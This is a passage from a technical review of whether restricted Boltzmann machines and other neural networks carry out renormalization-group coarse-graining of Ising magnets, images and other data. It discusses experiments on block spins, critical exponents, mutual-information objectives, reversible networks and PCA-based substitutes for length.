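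They also trained a single RBM that reduced 1,024 units to 64 in one layer, and it too developed patches. A network can therefore learn local summaries without a sequence of steps, so the patches alone do not support the claim that each layer performs one step of renormalization.

Temperature tests that claim more directly. Near the critical point, a step that doubles the lattice spacing also doubles the distance from the critical temperature, since y = 1 for this coupling. Three steps of block averaging on a 64-by-64 lattice gave estimated temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, in units where the critical temperature is 2.269. De Mello Koch and colleagues then trained a stack with layers of 4,096, 1,024, 256 and 64 units on critical data. When they fed it samples at temperatures of 2 or 2.269, the estimated temperature jumped once between layers and then stayed constant. With samples at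 2.7, the last layer was cooler than the one before it. They concluded that this result calls into question whether layers correspond to renormalization steps.

Those readings need some caution. A lattice's temperature can be estimated from how often neighbouring spins agree, but the hidden units of an RBM have no positions, and swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the machine's distribution over the data unchanged. Even a layer of perfect block spins would appear hot if its units were arranged in the wrong order.

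Taylor used a critical exponent to compare the layers with renormalization. The thesis uses 64-by-64 lattices, with 20,000 samples at each of eight couplings between 0.395 and 0.43, and hidden layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units. Local patches appeared at every coupling, but less reliably in deeper layers. Judged by the greatest distance between spins in a patch, about half the units in the second layer were local, and about a quarter in the third. Taylor then estimated ν, the exponent that describes how fast the correlation length grows as the temperature approaches its critical value. The exact value of ν is 1.

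| Layer | ν from block spins | ν from the RBM layer | ν from direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 1.93 |

The block spins stay close to the exact value of 1, unlike the RBM. The comparison is weak for the first two layers, because the RBM's correlation lengths fit the expected curve poorly and even directly simulated magnets gave values well away from 1. The RBM fails more clearly in the third layer, where its correlation lengths are close to zero.

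Noise may account for part of this. Taylor also tested a block-spin rule in which the new spin points up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ws)), where s is the average of the old block and w sets how closely the new spin follows it. The rule gave ν = 0.999 with w = 20, 0.987 with w = 5, and zero with w = 1. At w = 1, a block of four up spins produces an up spin only 73 per cent of the time. Such independent noise weakens the correlation between any two blocks by roughly the same factor, however far apart they are. But Taylor's fitting formula assumes perfect correlation at distance zero, so a weak correlation can look like a short-range one. An RBM with small weights would have the same problem, and its third layer may keep more large-scale structure than the exponent suggests.

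Taylor found a second discrepancy by running the stack backwards, using the trained machines to generate 64-by-64 lattices from 8-by-8 ones. Correlations in the generated lattices were too strong at distances below about 10 spacings and too weak between 10 and 20. The exponent was 0.76 for the generated lattices, compared with 0.97 for simulated ones.

### Passing samples repeatedly through one machine

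In 2018, Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo looked for renormalization in repeated passes through a single RBM, as did Shotaro Shiba Funai and Dimitrios Giataganas in another paper. As de Mello Koch and colleagues describe the method, one trains the RBM, passes a sample up to the hidden units and back down to the visible ones, and repeats the round trip many times. Both groups call the resulting sequence of visible configurations the RBM flow. The flow appears to lead to configurations typical of the critical point, whatever the starting temperature.

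Renormalization instead carries a magnet that is even slightly too hot or too cold further from the critical point at every step. Each step also leaves fewer spins, while the RBM flow keeps the same number. The RBM's round trip between its two layers resembles the standard way of drawing samples from it. The flow's destination therefore depends on the configurations to which the trained RBM assigns high probability, and no step changes the scale.

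These configurations reproduce some properties of a critical magnet surprisingly well. De Mello Koch and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with 100 visible and 81 hidden units, the sizes that Funai and Giataganas used. They trained the network on 20,000 samples of a 10-by-10 lattice at each of 60 temperatures from 0 to 5.9, or 1.2 million samples in all. A separate network, trained on the same samples with labels, estimated the temperature of each configuration in the flow.

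They first checked the magnetization, which near the critical temperature should vary as the 1/8 power of the distance from that temperature. The flow gave this exponent, although it took 26 passes to settle, whereas Funai and Giataganas had used 9. The check is modest evidence because it fits a curve with two free parameters to three temperatures. Magnetization is also an average over the whole lattice, so it does not depend on where the individual spins are.

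Correlations between positions are harder to reproduce by accident. At the critical point, they fall off with distance r as

1 / r^(2Δ)

where Δ, the scaling dimension, depends on what one is correlating. In two dimensions it equals 2 − y, with y the growth exponent of the matching coupling. For the spins themselves, which match the magnetic field with y = 15/8, Δ is 1/8. De Mello Koch and colleagues also used an energy-like quantity, defined at each site as the spin multiplied by the sum of its four neighbours, minus the average. It measures how well a spin agrees with its surroundings, and it matches the temperature, so Δ is 1.

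The RBM flow reproduced the spin exponent but not the energy exponent. Estimates of the spin exponent were slightly below 1/8 for configurations just under the critical temperature and slightly above 1/8 for those just over it, as they should be. Estimates of the energy exponent never settled as the flow got longer, and their error bars exceeded the range of the plot. Ordinary simulated samples on a lattice of the same size gave an energy exponent of 1.02 ± 0.04, so the small lattice did not cause the failure.

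De Mello Koch and colleagues read this as agreement at large scales and disagreement at small ones. The spin correlation at four lattice spacings is still 71 per cent of its value at one spacing, so it remains strong across the lattice. The energy correlation falls to 6 per cent over the same range, so on a 10-by-10 lattice almost everything measurable about the energy correlation comes from spins that are close together, where the RBM's configurations are wrong.

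That reading somewhat overstates how well the RBM does. Temperature is one of only two relevant directions at the Ising critical point, so the exponent that the flow misses describes the magnet's universal, large-scale behaviour. A flow that lost only irrelevant detail would have preserved both exponents.

### Redundant parameters and generalization

Some researchers hope that renormalization can also explain why networks generalize, or perform nearly as well on new data as on their training examples. A network with more parameters than examples could memorize the examples, noise included, and fail on anything else, but large networks often generalize well. *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch, 2020) proposes that most of the parameters are redundant for the same reason that most couplings in a magnet are irrelevant. On this view, a trained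 network has only a few effective parameters, and there are enough examples to determine them.

They tested the idea on an RBM with 6,400 visible units, one for each site of an 80-by-80 Ising lattice, and 1,600 hidden units. They trained its 10,240,000 weights on 40,000 samples. Singular value decomposition splits the weight matrix into pairs of patterns, one over the visible units and one over the hidden units, each pair with a strength called its singular value. An input that contains the visible pattern produces the matching hidden pattern, multiplied by the singular value, so patterns with a very small singular value hardly affect the output.

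The trained RBM had many small singular values, and a plot of them nearly coincided with the plot for block averaging. To get this match, the researchers let the blocks overlap and chose the block size that agreed best. The strongest patterns consisted entirely of long waves, while the weakest contained waves of every length. Each strong hidden pattern equalled its visible partner after a change of units. One version of renormalization removes the shortest wavelengths at each step. At its simplest fixed point, where different wavelengths do not interact, a step consists only of this removal and a rescaling. De Mello Koch and colleagues argue that the RBM performs the same operation.

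Their count of effective parameters includes only the 200 strongest patterns, which reduces the number from 10,240,000 to 1,280,000. These patterns contain no waves above a certain frequency, so the count excludes those waves too, which divides the number by 36 and leaves 35,555. The hidden patterns add nothing to the count because the visible ones determine them. Since 35,555 is less than 40,000, they conclude that the machine has too few effective parameters to overfit.

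This margin depends on their choice to drop singular values below a fifth of the largest. With 226 patterns instead of 200, the same calculation gives more than 40,000. Comparing parameters with samples is also crude, because each sample contains 6,400 spins, so the full training set has 256 million values. The test data also contain little large-scale structure for a network to find, because the correlation length is only about 1.1 lattice spacings at the chosen temperature of 4.

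Much of the evidence has a simpler explanation. On a lattice where every site is equivalent, the independent patterns of variation in the data are waves, and if neighbours tend to agree, the long waves vary most. Any method that keeps the directions of greatest variation will therefore keep long waves, including principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique with no layers and no training by small steps. De Mello Koch and colleagues found that the machine's 200 strongest patterns span nearly the same space as the 200 directions in which the data vary most. Their overlap measure, which equals 1 for perfect alignment, exceeded 0.8 in 177 of 200 directions. Ferromagnetic Ising data therefore can't show whether a network keeps patterns because they vary most or because their wavelengths are long. The two criteria would give opposite results in an antiferromagnet, where neighbours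 tend to disagree and the shortest waves vary most.

The same group found long-wave patterns in RBMs trained on handwritten digits, flowers and clouds. This extends the result beyond magnets, though neighbouring pixels in photographs, like neighbouring spins in a magnet, tend to have similar values. The cloud experiment is the weakest of the three because training started from weights that already averaged over blocks.

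The practical results are more persuasive. De Mello Koch and colleagues calculated an RBM's weights directly from the data by taking the directions of greatest variation and removing their short-wavelength components. On the digits, two passes of training from these weights gave about the same quality as eight from the usual random start. On 3,670 flower photographs, the calculated weights, without any training, often reconstructed unseen images better than an RBM trained for 1,000 passes. On larger versions of the photographs, an RBM started from random weights failed to learn, but one started from plain block averaging succeeded. Coarse-graining is evidently a good starting point for training networks of this kind. It remains open whether it also explains their generalization, because the experiments do not measure how error on new data changes with the number of effective parameters.

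### Networks trained to renormalize

Coarse-graining in a network can come from its design rather than from training. Many image-recognition networks contain average-pooling layers, which replace each two-by-two block of values with its mean. De Mello Koch and colleagues observe that this closely resembles block-spin averaging. Finding local blocks in such a network would therefore be little evidence of what training does.

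Chung and Kao's machine is an intermediate case, because they trained it only to fit Ising samples but built in a repeated pattern of weights. In two dimensions, the renormalization rule it learned left much weaker couplings between distant spins than the majority rule does. Physicists want these couplings to be weak because that keeps the renormalized model simple. In three dimensions, where the accepted temperature exponent is about 1.587, weights covering a 2-by-2-by-2 block gave 1.531 after one step and 1.587 after four, compared with 1.425 and 1.563 for the majority rule. Weights covering larger patches have more freedom to fit the data but gave only about 1.3 after the first step, so that freedom need not make a machine a better renormalizer.

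*Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, from October 2025, reports what happens when researchers show small networks the correct output of a renormalization step and train them to reproduce it. The step takes two independent random numbers, adds them and divides by √2. Repeating it turns almost any distribution with a mean of zero into a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, which is the fixed point. One can follow the change through the distribution's cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and the variance and continues with finer features of its shape. Each step multiplies the r-th cumulant by

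2^(1 − r/2)

The mean therefore grows by a factor of 1.41, the variance stays the same, and the fourth cumulant halves. In renormalization terms, the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal, and all higher cumulants are irrelevant.

A network that only adds and multiplies by constants learned this rule almost perfectly. Networks with nonlinear units, which most practical networks use, had more difficulty. For a network with two hidden units that apply a quadratic function, the researchers proved that no set of weights that treats the two inputs symmetrically can carry out the rule, even though exchanging the inputs doesn't change their sum. When the symmetric network was tested over repeated steps, its fourth cumulant was wrong by about 60,000 per cent and had the wrong sign. The same network without the symmetry constraint did far better.

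The symmetric constraint also hurt networks with rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. On Gaussian inputs, their variance was wrong by more than 60 per cent. Without the constraint, such a network can cancel the bend in the function by subtracting one hidden unit from the other. The constraint prevents this by giving both units the same output weight. On inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constrained network did as well as the purely linear one, presumably because the function is linear for positive numbers. Good results on one distribution are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the renormalization step itself.

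Repeating the step also reveals errors that do not show up after a single application. A graph neural network, which updates each point using messages from its neighbours, stayed close to the correct distribution for about eight steps and then quickly diverged from it. The researchers acknowledge that the task is far simpler than coarse-graining a magnet. Its inputs are independent, and the experimenters choose which two numbers to combine, so the network only has to learn the arithmetic, not which variables belong in the same block.

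## What decides which variables are kept

When physicists coarse-grain a magnet, they have already decided to predict its behaviour over long distances, and they judge every summary variable by that purpose. The samples don't determine that purpose. Lin and colleagues base a wider criticism on this point in the same paper that disputed the exact mapping. They argue that renormalization has little to do with unsupervised learning, the search for patterns in unlabelled data. They compare it instead to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. In a magnet the answers are large-scale quantities, and coarse-graining extracts the features that predict them.

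Their example is a mole of liquid. Someone knows the position and momentum of all its particles, around 10²³, and has to predict whether Alice will burn her finger when she touches the liquid. They need almost nothing except the temperature, which a very coarse description of the liquid supplies. The temperature would be nearly useless for predicting where one particular molecule will be a moment later.

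### Undoing a process one step at a time

Statisticians have a name for a summary that loses nothing a given question needs. A statistic T(x), meaning any quantity calculated from the data x, is sufficient for y if

P(y|x) = P(y|T(x))

so that anyone who knows T can predict y as well as someone who has all the data. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic, which makes it the most compressed summary that still answers the question in full.

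Lin and colleagues apply this to data that arise in stages, y₀ → y₁ → … → yₙ, where each stage is random, with probabilities that depend only on the stage before it. In their deliberately simple example, y₀ is a single bit, cat or dog. It influences the animal's colouring, shape and posture, which determine a two-dimensional picture. The next stages shift and resize the picture and add a random background. The learner is given only the final image and has to recover the bit.

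Let Tᵢ be the minimal sufficient statistic of the final image for stage i. The theorem states that Tᵢ is always a function of Tᵢ₊₁, so a learner can work backwards one stage at a time without losing anything it will need later. The proof starts from

P(yᵢ|yₙ) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|yₙ)

where the sum runs over all values of yᵢ₊₁. The first factor does not involve the image, because once yᵢ₊₁ is known, the later stages add no information about yᵢ. The second factor depends on the image only through Tᵢ₊₁. Hence Tᵢ₊₁ is sufficient for yᵢ as well, and the minimal statistic Tᵢ must be a function of it.

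As a numerical example of one backward step, suppose ear shape were the only stage between the species and the picture. Cats and dogs are equally common, 90 per cent of cats and 30 per cent of dogs have pointed ears, and, given the picture, pointed ears are 80 per cent probable. An animal with pointed ears is a cat with probability 0.75, and one with floppy ears is a cat with probability 0.125. The probability of a cat is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.625. The only information this calculation takes from the picture is the probability of pointed ears.

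The statistics a learner needs depend on the question throughout. For the cat-or-dog question, the final summary is a single probability. A learner that had to report the animal's posture would need a different summary of the same image, because the probability of a cat would be little help.

The theorem guarantees that the backward steps exist, but some may be impossible to carry out. In the worst case, Tᵢ₊₁ must contain a probability for every possible value of yᵢ₊₁, which is too many to write down when yᵢ₊₁ is a picture. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds these steps. Lin and colleagues therefore also consider approximate statistics, which lose a little mutual information but are much easier to compute. Their best example is cosmology, where astronomers reduce about 10¹² numbers from the Planck satellite to about ten cosmological parameters through a series of nearly lossless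 steps. They regard renormalization as another special case of such approximate distillation.

But the theorem's stages are steps in a generating process, and they need not correspond to sizes. Removing the background from a picture of a cat, for example, differs from removing fine detail. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that most machine-learning tasks do not require large-scale features, and suggest that some other transformation might then replace the change of scale. They leave open whether the physicists' ideas about fixed points would still be useful.

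Mehta and Schwab's mapping concerns machines trained without labels, so the criticism applies to it directly. Even without labels, an RBM still has an objective, which is to reproduce the probability of every arrangement of its visible units. This objective gives no preference to long distances. A mismatch between adjacent spins usually counts for more than one between spins at opposite ends of the lattice, because adjacent spins are more strongly correlated. Lin and colleagues allow one exception, MERA, the layered description of quantum states from which Bény started. Physicists can fit MERA to a quantum state without labels and obtain a renormalization flow. Lin and colleagues attribute this to MERA's special structure, and add that a generic model fitted in the same way cannot be interpreted as a renormalization flow.

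### Choosing variables by what they predict far away

An objective can also favor long distances without using labels. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed one that uses distant parts of the same sample as the target. It maximizes a quantity they call the real-space mutual information.

The method starts with a small block of the lattice, V. Around the block lies a buffer, about as wide as the block, which the calculation leaves out. Everything beyond the buffer is the environment, E. A hidden variable h summarizes the block through a rule P(h|V), which has the form of an RBM's conditional probability and therefore has adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to make

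I(h:E) = Σ P(h,E) log [ P(h,E) / (P(h)P(E)) ]

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all values of h and E. This is the mutual information between the summary and the environment. Without the buffer, much of it would come from spins just across the block's edge, and h would end up describing short-range correlations.

After training, the same rule replaces every block on the lattice with its hidden variable. This produces a smaller lattice, which supplies the samples for the next step, and the weights are then learned again from scratch. Koch-Janusz and Ringel limited the environment to a window three times as wide as the block. They maximized an approximation to the mutual information because the exact quantity requires probabilities that nobody can calculate for large regions. They estimated those probabilities with two RBMs trained in the usual way.

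For the two-dimensional Ising model with two-by-two blocks, a single hidden unit came to depend equally on all four spins, which is Kadanoff's block spin. With four hidden units, each came to depend on a different spin, as expected when no compression is needed. On a six-by-six block, the weights became concentrated along the boundary during training, because only the boundary spins interact with anything outside the block. Once those spins are known, the interior adds no information about the environment. A plain majority vote over a large block is therefore not quite optimal under the training objective.

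Koch-Janusz and Ringel then ran up to four renormalization steps on 128-by-128 lattices. Samples from below the critical temperature flowed towards order and those from above it towards disorder, which located the critical point to within 1 per cent. Their estimate of ν, the correlation-length exponent, was 1.0 ± 0.15. This agrees with the exact value of 1, but the error is too large for the agreement to be a demanding test.

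The dimer model is a better test, because its useful variables do not resemble the original ones. A dimer covers the edge between two neighbouring sites, and every site belongs to exactly one dimer. All complete coverings are equally probable. Physicists describe the model at large scales by assigning a height to each point of the lattice, and the slopes of this height behave like an electric field. The algorithm received only samples of dimers, but with eight-by-eight blocks and two hidden units, it learned one pattern of weights that detects the vertical field and another that detects the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields.

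Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added extra spins to these samples as noise. The spins were strongly coupled in pairs, but each pair was independent of the dimers and of all other pairs. The pairs formed a conspicuous regular pattern, yet the trained weights on them were zero. The researchers already knew the right answer for both models, so these results validate the method but don't show that it would find unknown variables in a harder system.

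### Why a standard RBM picks other variables

On the same dimer data, an RBM trained to reproduce the distribution learned weight patterns that were orthogonal to these, meaning the two sets did not overlap. Koch-Janusz and Ringel conclude that such machines do not generally perform renormalization, contrary to Mehta and Schwab's claim.

Three spins in one block are enough to show how this can happen. Let n₁ and n₂ be noise spins that agree with each other 88 per cent of the time and are independent of everything else. Let s be a third spin that agrees with some distant spin 75 per cent of the time. Only one hidden unit is available.

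| What the hidden unit follows | Improvement in the fit to the block, in bits per sample | Information about the distant spin, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The noise pair | 0.47 | 0 |
| The spin s | 0 | 0.19 |

An RBM trained on the block fits it perfectly with weights of 1.34 on n₁ and n₂ and zero on s, because within the block s is an independent coin toss and needs no hidden unit. A machine that instead maximizes information about the distant spin puts all its weight on s. The two machines put their weight on different variables, although they were given the same block and each did its task as well as possible.

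An RBM that covered the whole lattice and had plenty of hidden units would have to represent the long-range correlation too. The two objectives conflict when hidden units are scarce, which is the case of interest for coarse-graining. In a ferromagnet, however, they favour similar variables, because the local average accounts for much of the correlation inside a block and also predicts distant spins well. This may explain why RBMs did fairly well in the Ising experiments, and it makes Ising samples poorly suited to telling the two objectives apart.

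### How the choice affects the coarse description

Physicists want a renormalized model to be simple as well as informative, with interactions that reach only a short distance, because otherwise the next renormalization step will be harder than the last. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, by Lenggenhager and colleagues, shows that if each hidden variable keeps all the information its block contained about the environment, the renormalized interactions reach no farther than the original ones.

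The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a single row of spins, with blocks large enough that only adjacent blocks interact. Once every spin in a block is known, the environment on its left is independent of the environment on its right. If the block's hidden variable h keeps all the information the block had about both environments, they are also independent once h alone is known. The renormalized model then needs no interaction that jumps across h. In higher dimensions, a line or plane of hidden variables takes the place of h.

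A single binary variable can rarely keep all the information a block of spins holds about its environment. Lenggenhager and colleagues therefore calculated how much is kept by every rule that turns two spins into one in an Ising chain, with a buffer of one spin on each side and a coupling of 0.1. Among rules whose output closely follows the block, decimation kept the most and the majority rule kept the least. A direct calculation puts their shares at about 50 and 30 per cent of the information in the block. At a coupling of 1, the shares are 76 and 74 per cent, because the two spins usually agree and it matters less which one the rule uses.

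The rule that kept more information also produced the simpler renormalized model. Under decimation, the couplings between second neighbours and among groups of four spins vanished, whereas the majority rule left both. Lenggenhager and colleagues explain that decimation fixes every second spin, so the remaining ones can fluctuate only in isolation. The majority rule fixes only the average of each block, so fluctuations can extend over several blocks and couple them. They found a similar pattern in a row of 16 spins with some bonds missing at random, where neighbouring renormalized couplings were statistically independent only if the rule kept the most information. No general proof covers rules that lose some information, so the claim that keeping more information gives simpler interactions rests on examples like these.

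In two dimensions the ranking reverses, and the majority rule is better than decimation. This is because a binary hidden variable holds at most one bit, while the sum of two spins has three possible values and can carry up to 1.58 bits. When the spins disagree, the majority rule has to choose a value at random. In one dimension, the left spin of a block is close to the left environment and the right spin to the right environment, so ties are common and the random choices lose much of the information in the sum. Decimation avoids this loss by copying one spin. In two dimensions, all the spins in a block interact with the same connected surroundings, which makes their average more informative and ties less frequent.

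Lenggenhager and colleagues checked this in a small model in which four block spins interact with one environmental variable. The majority rule kept more information than decimation at every coupling they tried. Taking the majority of only three spins kept exactly as much information as taking the majority of all four, because leaving out one spin breaks a two-two tie as randomly as a coin flip would.

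So which variables are kept depends on both the objective and the number and type of variables available for the summary, which are usually fixed in advance. Lenggenhager and colleagues also show that one cannot first find the most informative combination of spins and then compress it into the available variable. In the row of spins, that procedure would choose the sum and retain less information than simple copying.

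### When the most informative variable is the most relevant one

Maximizing information about a chosen target is a known problem in the theory of compression. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, compresses V into h by minimizing

I(h:V) − β I(h:E)

The first term penalizes storing details of V, the second rewards predicting the target E, and β sets the balance between them. Koch-Janusz and Ringel describe their method as a variant of the information bottleneck, with the distant environment as the target and the size of h limited in advance. "Relevant" in this theory means informative about the target, while in renormalization it means growing under coarse-graining. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) examines how the two senses are related.

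Koch-Janusz and Ringel offer an informal argument that the senses agree: the combinations of spins most strongly correlated with the environment are the ones that belong to the most relevant couplings. A rough calculation supports them under certain conditions. At the critical point of a two-dimensional magnet, correlations fall off with distance r as 1/r^(2Δ), where Δ is the scaling dimension. When a correlation is weak, the mutual information is proportional to its square, so it falls off roughly as

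1 / r^(4Δ)

The Ising spin has Δ = 1/8 and the energy-like quantity has Δ = 1, so moving the environment ten times further away reduces the information the spin carries about it by a factor of about 3, and the information the energy carries by a factor of 10,000. At large enough distances, the quantity with the smallest Δ, and therefore the largest growth exponent y = 2 − Δ, must be the most informative.

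The calculation depends on several assumptions. The system has to be at its critical point, or close enough that correlations follow a power law over the relevant distances. Further from the critical point, correlations fall off exponentially, and the most informative quantity is instead the one with the longest correlation length. The buffer has to be wide, because at short range a quantity with a large Δ can still be the better predictor. The hidden variable also has to be able to express the most informative quantity. An RBM's hidden unit responds to a weighted sum of spins, which suits the magnetization but not the energy, because the energy is a sum of products of spins. Most importantly, the target has to be the distant environment. The bottleneck is well defined for other targets, but the most informative variables may then be unrelated to the quantities that grow under coarse-graining.

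### Networks that sort without discarding

All these methods discard information. Apenko (2009), in *Information Theory and Renormalization Group Flows*, measures the average loss in one step as the entropy of the eliminated variables given the remaining ones. For the Ising row with a coupling of 1, decimation loses 0.31 bits for each spin it removes. The surviving spins are more weakly coupled and therefore more random, so the entropy per spin rises from 0.53 to 0.74 bits, even though the row's total entropy falls. Apenko shows that for certain decimation rules the entropy per site always grows along the flow, which makes the flow irreversible.

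A network can avoid the loss by keeping the variables that coarse-graining would eliminate. Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, built one from invertible blocks, each of which turns four neighbouring variables into four new ones from which the old values can be recovered exactly. The network alternates between disentangling layers, whose blocks make their four variables less correlated, and decimating layers, whose blocks pass one variable up to the next layer and set the other three aside. The variables from all levels together still determine the original configuration. Run backwards, the network turns independent Gaussian noise into sample configurations of the magnet, and noise that enters at a higher level affects a larger area.

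Training brings the network's distribution as close as possible to that of the physical system, using the energy function but no samples. Li and Wang tested the method on a 16-by-16 Ising lattice at the critical point, after replacing the two-valued spins with an equivalent set of continuous variables. Each of the four variables at the top responded to its own region of the lattice. The network's variables were not completely independent, but they shared much less mutual information than the physical ones, and simulations that used them reached the correct result much faster.

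The design of Li and Wang's network fixes how many variables move up a level, one in four, and the training objective determines which ones. The objective treats the variables set aside as independent noise, so anything correlated over long distances has to go to a higher level. Li and Wang point out that the result need not match textbook renormalization. A physicist applies one fixed transformation repeatedly and looks for fixed points, whereas their network may use a different transformation at each level to reach a distribution chosen beforehand. The network's transformations also have inverses, so they form a true group.

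In *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, Zhao, Fogler and You adapt this design to track couplings, which Li and Wang's network does not do. Their network, RGFlow, carries out a single renormalization step by combining a coarse configuration with independent Gaussian noise to produce a finer one. Training adjusts both the network and the coarse couplings until the finer configurations have the right distribution. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier work showed that making the discarded variables as independent as possible is equivalent to maximizing the mutual information with the environment.

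They could solve one case exactly, a row of sites that each hold a real number φ instead of a spin. The energy contains a term that makes neighbours similar and another, of strength r, that pulls each value towards zero. The best transformation keeps every second site, up to a constant factor, so it is decimation. The noise variable is also easy to interpret. It is the difference between a removed site's value and the value one would expect from its two neighbours, again up to a factor. Anyone who has the kept sites and these differences can rebuild the row. The new coupling is

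r′ = 4r + r²

which exactly halves the correlation length measured in the new spacing, as a step that doubles the spacing should.

For the two-dimensional version with an additional φ⁴ term, which has the same critical behaviour as the Ising model, Zhao and colleagues had to train the network numerically. They found a fixed point between order and disorder and estimated ν as 0.885 ± 0.015, whereas the exact value is 1. The stated error is evidently too small to cover their approximations. The coarse lattices had only two-by-two sites, and the model could not include the further couplings that a real renormalization step would generate. They also found a mistake in their gradient calculation while finishing the paper, though a comparison with the correct gradients suggests that it hardly affected this result.

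A reversible network discards no information, so its user can decide later which variables to keep. The variables at the top are enough to find the magnetization, but measuring how closely adjacent spins align requires those at the bottom.

### Two questions about the same pictures

Lin and colleagues describe a toy model of images in which the same conflict can be calculated. The brightness φ varies over a plane, and the Hamiltonian is

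H = ∫ [ y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + … ] d²r

Here y₀ penalizes nonzero brightness, y₁ penalizes steep changes and y₂ penalizes sharp curvature. Averaging over blocks b pixels wide multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, each step makes y₀ four times as large, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by four. Lin and colleagues therefore treat y₀ and y₁ as signal and y₂ onwards as noise, assuming that the classes differ in their coarse features.

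Each of these pictures is a sum of waves, and the variance of a wave with length ℓ is proportional to 1/(y₀ + y₁k² + y₂k⁴), where k = 2π/ℓ. Suppose two people label the same collection of pictures. The first labels them by whether y₀ is 1 or 2, and the second by whether y₂ is 1 or 2. The other parameters in the formula are 1.

| Difference between the classes | Fall in variance of waves 16 units long | Fall in variance of waves 4 units long |
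|---|---|---|
| y₀ is 2 instead of 1 | 46% | 9% |
| y₂ is 2 instead of 1 | 2% | 39% |

A learner that averaged away every wave shorter than about 8 units could still sort the pictures by y₀, if the pictures were large enough to contain many long waves. It would have almost no information left about y₂.

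## What takes the place of length in images and text

Block spins, long waves and distant environments all depend on knowing how far apart two variables are. The lattice gives these distances in a magnet, and the pixel grid gives them in a photograph. Words in a sentence have an order, but a pronoun may depend on a name twenty words earlier and hardly at all on the word next to it. The columns in a table of medical records, such as age, weight and blood pressure, don't even have a meaningful order.

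### What distance does in a magnet

Physicists use distance to order variables from fine to coarse, which determines what each renormalization step removes first. They also use it to limit which variables interact directly. Nemenman (2017), in *Renormalizing complex models*, argues that the second use is harder to replace. For a hundred two-valued variables, the most general Hamiltonian has one coupling for every group of variables, or about 10³⁰. If variables interact only in pairs, only with their neighbours, and in the same way everywhere, a single coupling remains. Physicists impose such restrictions before they renormalize, and Nemenman calls this the Landau step, after Lev Landau. Nobody could run renormalization on 10³⁰ couplings, but it can sort a handful into relevant and irrelevant ones.

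Even in physics, what counts as local depends on the choice of variables. Greenspan and colleagues mention a smoothing procedure for the critical Ising model that is nonlocal in terms of spins but local in a different, equivalent set of variables. They warn that a scheme based on the wrong definition of closeness could produce a cryptic description of a network in which everything interacts with everything else.

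Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, add that a network's inputs can be arbitrary. In a magnet, one can use the dimension of space to estimate which couplings grow. A list of unrelated measurements, such as age and blood pressure, has no such space, and one cannot rotate age into blood pressure as one rotates north into east. They propose to define scale through the renormalization procedure itself, and work this out for untrained networks.

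Ranking features requires only an ordering. A flow also requires a step that turns one description into another of the same kind, so that one can follow its parameters and see which of them grow. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for length:

| Substitute for length | Fine end | Coarse end | What a step removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Patterns that vary little | Patterns that vary a lot | The pattern with the least variance |
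| Noise level | Clean data | Pure noise | Whatever is weaker than the noise |
| Depth in a grammar | Letters or pixels | The class of the whole | The choice between synonyms |
| Context length | The last few characters | Thousands of characters | The more recent text, or nothing |

### Variance in place of wavelength

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the patterns that vary most in a dataset. In the Ising magnet, these are the long waves. Bradde and Bialek (2016), in *PCA meets RG*, propose dropping the low-variance patterns from any dataset, even if its variables have no positions.

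They start from variables φᵢ whose distribution is nearly Gaussian:

P ∝ exp( −½ Σ φᵢKᵢⱼφⱼ − (g/4!) Σ φᵢ⁴ )

The matrix K encodes the correlations, and the coupling g measures a small departure from a Gaussian. When g is zero, each pattern has a variance of 1/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue in K. A step lowers the cutoff Λ, the largest eigenvalue that the description keeps, and then rescales the variables to restore their average variance. Suppose the number of patterns with eigenvalues below λ grows as λ^α. Bradde and Bialek's calculation then gives, for small g,

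g ∝ Λ^(α−2)

If α is less than 2, g grows as the cutoff falls, so the non-Gaussian term is relevant. If α is greater than 2, the term is irrelevant and the distribution becomes more Gaussian. The spectrum of variances plays the role that the dimension of space plays in a magnet. For a magnet in D dimensions, α equals D/2, which reproduces the textbook result that this term is relevant below four dimensions.

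The variance of the n-th largest pattern should fall as n^(−1/α), so α can be read from a plot of real data. If the variance falls as n^(−2/3), α is 1.5, and halving Λ removes about 65 per cent of the patterns and multiplies g by 1.41. The formula applies only when α is above 1. Photographs are a borderline case because the variance of their waves falls roughly as the inverse square of the wave number, which in two dimensions makes α equal to 1.

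Bradde and Bialek tried the procedure on recordings of 160 neurons in a retina responding to films of natural scenes. They combined eight successive time bins of 20 milliseconds, which gave 1,280 variables. The variances formed a nearly continuous spectrum, with no gap to separate signal from noise. They measured shape by the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Once they had removed about 90 per cent of the patterns, this ratio hardly changed further, and its median stayed well above 3. Sums of many weakly dependent variables would have approached 3, so the result suggests a non-Gaussian fixed point.

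For daily returns on 2,048 New York Stock Exchange assets, the same measure instead moved first towards the Gaussian value and then away from it, turning when about a tenth of the patterns remained. The spectrum of the other nine tenths closely matched what pure sampling noise would produce with only 2,356 trading days of data. Bradde and Bialek point out that this boundary between noise and structure comes from the finite sample, not the market. With more days of data, some of the patterns below it might prove real.

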